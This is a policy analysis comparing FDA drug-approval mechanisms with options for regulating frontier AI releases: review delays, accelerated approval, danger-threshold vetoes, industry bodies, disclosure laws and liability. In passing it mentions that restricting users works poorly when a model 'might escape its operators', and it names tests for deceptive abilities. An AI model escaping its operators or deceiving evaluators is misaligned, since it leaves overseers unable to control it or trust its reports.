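*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays in use. This exaggerates the problem, because the drug figure includes discovery and trials, while the proposed AI reviews would last weeks or months. But a model can stop being its developer's newest long before it goes out of use. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, followed it with GPT-5.5, and was previewing GPT-5.6 by 26 June, so the first two versions were the newest for an average of less than two months.

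The table shows how much of a model's useful life a delay would take up, using three illustrative ways of measuring that life.

| Length of delay | Newest model for 2 months | Ahead of open models for 6 months | In use for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, sought by some in industry | 23% | 8% | 4% |
| 19 days, the hold on Fable 5 | 31% | 10% | 5% |
| 30 days, the limit in the June order | 49% | 16% | 8% |
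| 90 days, the limit in the May draft | All | 49% | 25% |
| 9.6 months, the FDA's median review | All | All | 80% |

A 9.6-month review takes up only 4% of the useful life of a drug that doctors prescribe for 20 years. An AI regulator that worked at the FDA's pace would approve many models only after better ones had replaced them.

The percentages measure lost time rather than lost value, since users still have the previous version. A review causes no delay if it happens during the developer's own testing, so starting it early may matter as much as keeping it short. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the preview, and the 30 days in the June order could overlap with a company's tests in the same way.

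### Critics and supporters of approval

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody outside the government knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what made them safe enough later. It considers FDA-style approval unsuitable for AI but thinks the June process was in some ways worse. Congress limits the FDA's power, and the agency must give technical reasons that a company can challenge, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

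Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some details secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But that doesn't justify hiding the legal basis for a hold or how to appeal it. Without a published standard, outsiders also can't tell whether officials applied the same threshold to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Cato wants Congress to write clear rules and limit officials' power. The left-leaning Center for American Progress also wants Congress to act, and would accept a temporary power to restrict models if courts could review its use. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, even though it lost its own models for 19 days.

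*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects to approval because it would favour large companies that can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays. The essay also argues that requiring a licence for systems that produce speech might violate the First Amendment. It supports voluntary testing and early access for cybersecurity defenders instead.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, wants a stricter system in which AI companies would have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. He made the proposal in a podcast interview, and *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported it in October. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the interview, says that he put the cost of convincing the FDA about a drug at around a billion dollars and thought AI should face at least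 a similar requirement. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a longer Chinese account, says that he considers AI too valuable to science, medicine and education to stop developing it.

Under pre-market approval, Anthropic would have had to show before 9 June that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, and officials would not have needed to find a danger afterwards. But the comparison with drugs doesn't settle what would count as proof, and a rule requiring models to be impossible to jailbreak would have kept every frontier model off the market.

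Hinton's forecast also makes it harder to copy the FDA. He guessed that the situation could become much worse within one or two years, while drug trials and review together can take more than seven years. If he is right, an AI regulator would have to start with tests that developers can already run and improve them while using them.

Later that month, Nichols (2026) reported that Hinton had also joined Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, and about 400 others in calling for an international AI regulator. Such a regulator could review Chinese models as well as American ones if China took part. It would have to review open models before companies published the weights.

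## Designs that reduce one error without raising the other

In the American reviews of 2026, officials mostly chose between blocking a model's release and allowing it. Drug regulators can also approve a drug provisionally, for certain patients, or for the length of an emergency, and they can commit to deciding by a fixed date. Lowering the approval threshold lets through more good products and more harmful ones. Changing the procedure can sometimes avoid this tradeoff, if the change saves time without discarding evidence or makes a mistaken approval easier to correct.

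### Time limits

Under the 1938 drug law, a firm could start selling a drug after sixty days if officials did nothing, which is the strongest kind of time limit. Automatic approval protects good drugs from a slow or understaffed agency, but it also lets through harmful drugs that nobody has had time to examine. An official who is unsure about a drug has to keep objecting to prevent its approval, as Frances Kelsey did when she repeatedly told thalidomide's American licensee that its application was incomplete. Automatic approval may simply lead cautious officials to raise formal objections when they would otherwise have stayed silent.

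Congress ended automatic permission to sell new drugs in 1962, but a similar rule still applies to human trials, which a firm may begin thirty days after filing its plans unless the FDA puts them on hold. Automatic permission is safer for trials than for sales because a first trial usually involves no more than 100 people under medical supervision.

The 1992 user-fee law set deadlines for FDA reviews without making approval automatic when the agency misses one, so a drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Reviews became much shorter under the law, though safety problems seem to have been more common among drugs approved just before the deadline. Extra time for difficult applications should help, and the FDA can already add three months when a firm submits major new data during a review. Setting a deadline without money for more reviewers would probably make these safety problems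 worse.

### Accelerated approval

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug on early signs of benefit, pending a later trial to confirm it. Between 1992 and 2022 the FDA granted it to cancer drugs for 167 uses. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) found that by August 2024, 102 of these uses had regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The initial evidence was thin. The typical trial had 130 patients, most trials had no comparison group, and only two of the 133 trials behind the uses later confirmed or withdrawn had survival as their main measure.

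The confirmed uses took a median of 3.1 years to reach regular approval, and the withdrawn ones stayed available for 3.8. Multiplying by the number of approvals gives about 316 years of early access to confirmed treatments and 119 years of access to failed ones. By this rough calculation, the scheme was worthwhile if a year of a failed treatment did less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a year of a confirmed one did good. But the calculation does not account for the 34 unresolved cases or the number of patients taking each drug. Some confirmed drugs may also do little, since two-thirds of the original trials showed only a low benefit on a European rating scale.

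The main weakness is delay in the confirming trial. A quarter of these trials had not started when the FDA approved the drug. Uses that were later withdrawn took a median of 7.3 years to remove if no trial was under way at approval, and 3.8 years if one was. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for it. Removal may be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirming trial failed in 2019, but the agency did not remove the drug until 2023.

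A December 2022 law lets the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress could also make approval lapse when a company misses its deadline. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* suggests that this rule would mostly affect weaker drugs, because the most beneficial ones tend to finish their confirming trials soonest. The rule would sometimes remove a good drug whose trial had trouble finding patients.

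### How often companies finish follow-up studies

The FDA also requires follow-up studies for drugs with ordinary approval. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies (31%) it required for drugs approved in 2008. Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013) reports that they had submitted results from another eight. Drugs with expedited review probably needed follow-up most, because researchers had tested their efficacy in a median of 104 patients, compared with 508 for the other drugs.

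Newer figures are similar. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, the agency imposed 316 study requirements in the year to September 2018. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and submitted results for another 6%. Another 24% were behind schedule, and the FDA had released companies from 20%, for example because a study was no longer feasible. Most of the rest were unfinished but still on schedule.

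Companies fulfilled a larger share, 69%, of the studies from the same year that they had agreed to without a legal requirement. The two groups contain different kinds of study, so this doesn't show that requiring a study makes companies less likely to complete it. More than half of the overdue requirements are for studies in children, which are often hard to run. Studies for accelerated approvals were behind schedule less often than the rest, with 19 of 113 open studies late in September 2024.

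### Emergencies and foreign approvals

In a declared emergency, the FDA may authorise a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks and there is no adequate approved alternative. In March 2020 the agency authorised hydroxychloroquine for patients in hospital with COVID-19 on weak evidence, then revoked the authorisation in June after a large British trial found that the drug did not prevent deaths. But it required large trials before authorising COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer's vaccine received emergency authorisation in December 2020 and full approval the following August, so Americans had it eight months earlier than they would have under the full process.

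Emergency authorisation therefore reduces false refusals but adds some false approvals, and the number added depends on the evidence officials still require. Officials can also revoke it more easily than ordinary approval, without the long process that kept Makena on sale.

A country can also accept another regulator's approval. Suppose two regulators each approve 10% of harmful drugs and refuse 20% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a country accepts any drug that either has approved, it lets in 19% of harmful drugs and refuses only 4% of good ones. Accepting either approval therefore works much like lowering the approval threshold. The benefit is clearer when a second review would only repeat the first, because skipping it saves time and loses little information. Since January 2024, Britain has had a fast route for drugs that trusted foreign regulators have already approved.

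Recognizing foreign approvals would get Americans few drugs sooner, since firms applied to the FDA first for 70% of the drugs in the study by Papanicolas and colleagues. Japan has more to gain, though recognition can't make a company sell there. Recognition can also spread one country's mistake to others. If the FDA had treated thalidomide's sale in West Germany as proof of safety, Kelsey could not have delayed the drug's approval in the United States.

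### Restricted use and monitoring

Some drugs, like thalidomide, are good for certain patients and dangerous for others. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, so the FDA required regular blood tests when it approved the drug in 1989. Such restrictions can avoid both a ban and unrestricted sale, but the paperwork keeps some patients from a drug they need. The FDA ended its compulsory programme for clozapine in 2025, partly to make treatment easier to get.

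Monitoring after approval should help regulators correct a false approval sooner. In 2007 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers to watch for side effects and order new safety studies. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues compared 560 drugs approved before or after the change. The agency took a safety action within five years on 21% of the earlier drugs and 14% of the later ones. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, the researchers found that the new powers had no statistically significant effect on the time to the first action.

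Among drugs on which the FDA took action within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The FDA may have become faster at spotting problems, but the comparison leaves out every drug on which it took no early action, including any whose dangers it missed. A regulator should therefore be wary of approving a doubtful drug assuming that monitoring will reveal the harm in time.

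### The same designs for AI models

The June executive order already resembles a time limit with automatic approval, because a developer that shares its model can go ahead after the 30 days. This is a reasonable default for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off if a later test finds a serious problem. Publishing a model's weights should require explicit approval, since nobody can recall them.

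A regulator could adapt accelerated approval to AI by granting a hosted model a provisional licence that lapses after, say, 60 days unless the developer has finished the agreed tests. A drug may still be on sale after a six-year follow-up study, but hardly anyone would probably still be using an AI model after that long. The regulator would therefore need results within weeks, which is possible for harms that appear quickly in use but not for slow ones, such as students learning less.

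An emergency rule could give defenders access to a powerful model before its public release during a wave of cyberattacks. The government did something similar when it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the controls. Restricting who can use a model works well against misuse for cyberattacks but poorly when the model itself might escape its operators.

Recognition of foreign approvals looks different for AI because a dangerous model released in one country threatens the others whether or not they approve it. Refusing the model at home after it has been released abroad may achieve little, so the strictness of the first review matters more. Carpenter and Ezell argue that if every country had the same rules, regulators could no longer learn from one another's experiments.

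### A veto above a danger threshold

A regulator can avoid many false refusals by reviewing only the models most likely to be dangerous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. He compares it to the agency that regulates aviation. The proposal covers only the small class of models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm.

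The earlier illustration had 10,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and tests that caught 80% of dangerous models and flagged 10% of safe ones. Suppose a quick check of abilities sends only 500 of these models to the regulator, including 90 of the dangerous ones.

| | Review every model | Review 500 models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 80 | 72 |
| Dangerous models released | 20 | 28 |
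| Safe models refused | 990 | 41 |

The narrower veto spares 949 safe models and lets through eight more dangerous ones. It is the better choice unless a dangerous model does more than about 119 times as much harm as a safe one does good. If a missed model could cause a catastrophe, the harm might easily exceed that, so the first check would have to miss far fewer than one dangerous model in ten. A threshold based on what a model can do is more likely to achieve this than one based on computing power, because a computing-power threshold becomes outdated as training gets more efficient.

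### Review by an industry body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokers and oversees them under government supervision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", as SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

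The idea quickly attracted support. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the idea's backers and reports that Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". By mid-July the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

An industry body could hire people who understand the models and pay them well, which should make reviews quicker and reduce false alarms. The danger is that companies would be paying for their own examiners. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry ones, though the public governors may have conflicts of interest too. The body would also have early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies.

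An approval system can work with industry funding. Drug companies' fees have helped pay for FDA reviews since 1992, but the companies do not write the FDA's standards or sit on a board above its reviewers. Under a similar separation in a Council on Foreign Relations proposal, only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, while companies could fund shared testing tools. Established companies with influence over the standards might also favour ones that they can meet and newcomers cannot, which would add false refusals that a government agency has less reason to make.

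Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but thinks they cannot replace public oversight. That seems right for the power to block a release, but such a body could still run the tests and leave the final decision to officials who don't depend on its members.

### Disclosure without a veto

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) relies on disclosure. Companies design and publish their own safety practices and report serious incidents, and the state checks what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a response to the dilemma that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Disclosure produces that evidence in the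 meantime. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

A disclosure requirement gives the state no power to refuse a model, so the state cannot wrongly refuse one. Reporting costs may still discourage a small developer, but they are tiny compared with the cost of a drug trial. Disclosure can also prevent some harm if customers avoid a model with poor results or a company fixes a problem before having to report it. But a developer that honestly reports a serious danger may still release the model.

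In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argued that transparency is not enough without binding standards. The signatories wanted the government to set these standards and independent auditors to examine the models. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. If so, even getting reliable evidence from disclosure requires inspections. Singer and colleagues likewise consider SB 53 only a first step and want a stronger system for checking companies' claims.

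### Liability after harm

A country could instead let companies release what they like and make them pay for the damage. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that determine when this is better than regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about the risks than officials do, because they can choose the most sensible precautions. It is also often cheaper to run, since courts act only after an accident. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm, or when victims might never sue.

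These conditions often favour liability for everyday AI harms, such as a faulty product that loses a customer money. The victim can usually identify the company, and the company can pay. Developers also know their own models better than any official. The case for liability is weaker for a catastrophe. Developers' knowledge counts for less because they can't reliably predict the risk either, and a victim may be unable to show which model helped an attacker.

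The limit on what a company can pay is the most serious problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. Let *x* be its spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* its assets. Society would like to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

but the company's own expected cost is only

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

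Suppose a company has $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a $1 billion precaution would lower its probability by one in 1,000. The precaution saves society $10 billion on average but saves the company only $100 million, so a company that cared only about money would not take it. It would also release some models whose expected harm exceeds their benefits, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

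The gap would be far larger for human extinction. At Mulligan's low figure of $2.1 million per life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of about $17 quadrillion. A company able to pay $1 trillion would cover about 1/17,000 of that loss. Higher damages would not help, since the company could not pay them.

One remedy is to admit only companies with enough assets to pay, a rule that Shavell (2005) analyses. But no company has enough for a catastrophe of this size, and no insurer could cover the rest. A government could instead charge each company a yearly tax equal to the expected harm beyond what it could pay. In the example, the tax would be $9.9 billion if the yearly risk were 0.1%, and about $1 billion if it were 0.01%. The company would argue for the lower estimate, a difficulty that Guerreiro and colleagues found with taxes on AI.

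Regulation is imperfect too, because officials don't know exactly how much precaution each company should take. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. For AI, this supports requiring approval for the few models that could cause a catastrophe and allowing lawsuits for ordinary harms from any model.

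Liability can also discourage useful products. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) finds that the law should shield companies from lawsuits when an activity brings large benefits to other people, since the company would bear the damages without receiving those benefits. It also finds that regulators who use approval should be lenient. Lenient approval makes sense when regulators can withdraw a product after bad news, as with most drugs and hosted models, but not for publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

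### The designs compared

The table compares each design with ordinary approval, in which a regulator fully reviews every product before sale. The entries are judgments based on the evidence and reasoning above, because for several designs nobody has measured both errors.

| Design | False refusal | False approval | Reversing a mistaken approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval after a time limit | Lower, unless officials object just to gain time | Higher | Possible only with a separate power to withdraw |
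| Deadline without automatic approval | Lower | Probably higher close to the deadline | No change |
| Accelerated approval | Lower | Higher until the confirming trial ends | Possible, but has often taken years |
| Emergency authorisation | Lower | Higher, depending on the evidence required | Quicker than for full approval |
| Recognition of foreign approvals | Lower | Higher, and one mistake can spread | Each country must act |
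| Approval for limited users | Lower, though some people still go without | Lower than with full release | Easier, unless someone copies the product |
| Monitoring with power to withdraw | Lower if it allows earlier approval | Shorter if monitoring works | Possible for drugs and hosted models, but not for published weights |
| Veto above a danger threshold | Much lower | Higher if the first check misses dangerous models | No change |
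| Industry body under supervision | Lower if reviews are faster, but perhaps higher for newcomers | Higher if members weaken the tests | Depends on its legal powers |
| Disclosure without a veto | Close to none | Higher | Needs another law |
| Liability alone | Low, though lawsuits may deter good products | Higher, above all for harms too large to pay for | Money can compensate victims but not undo the harm |
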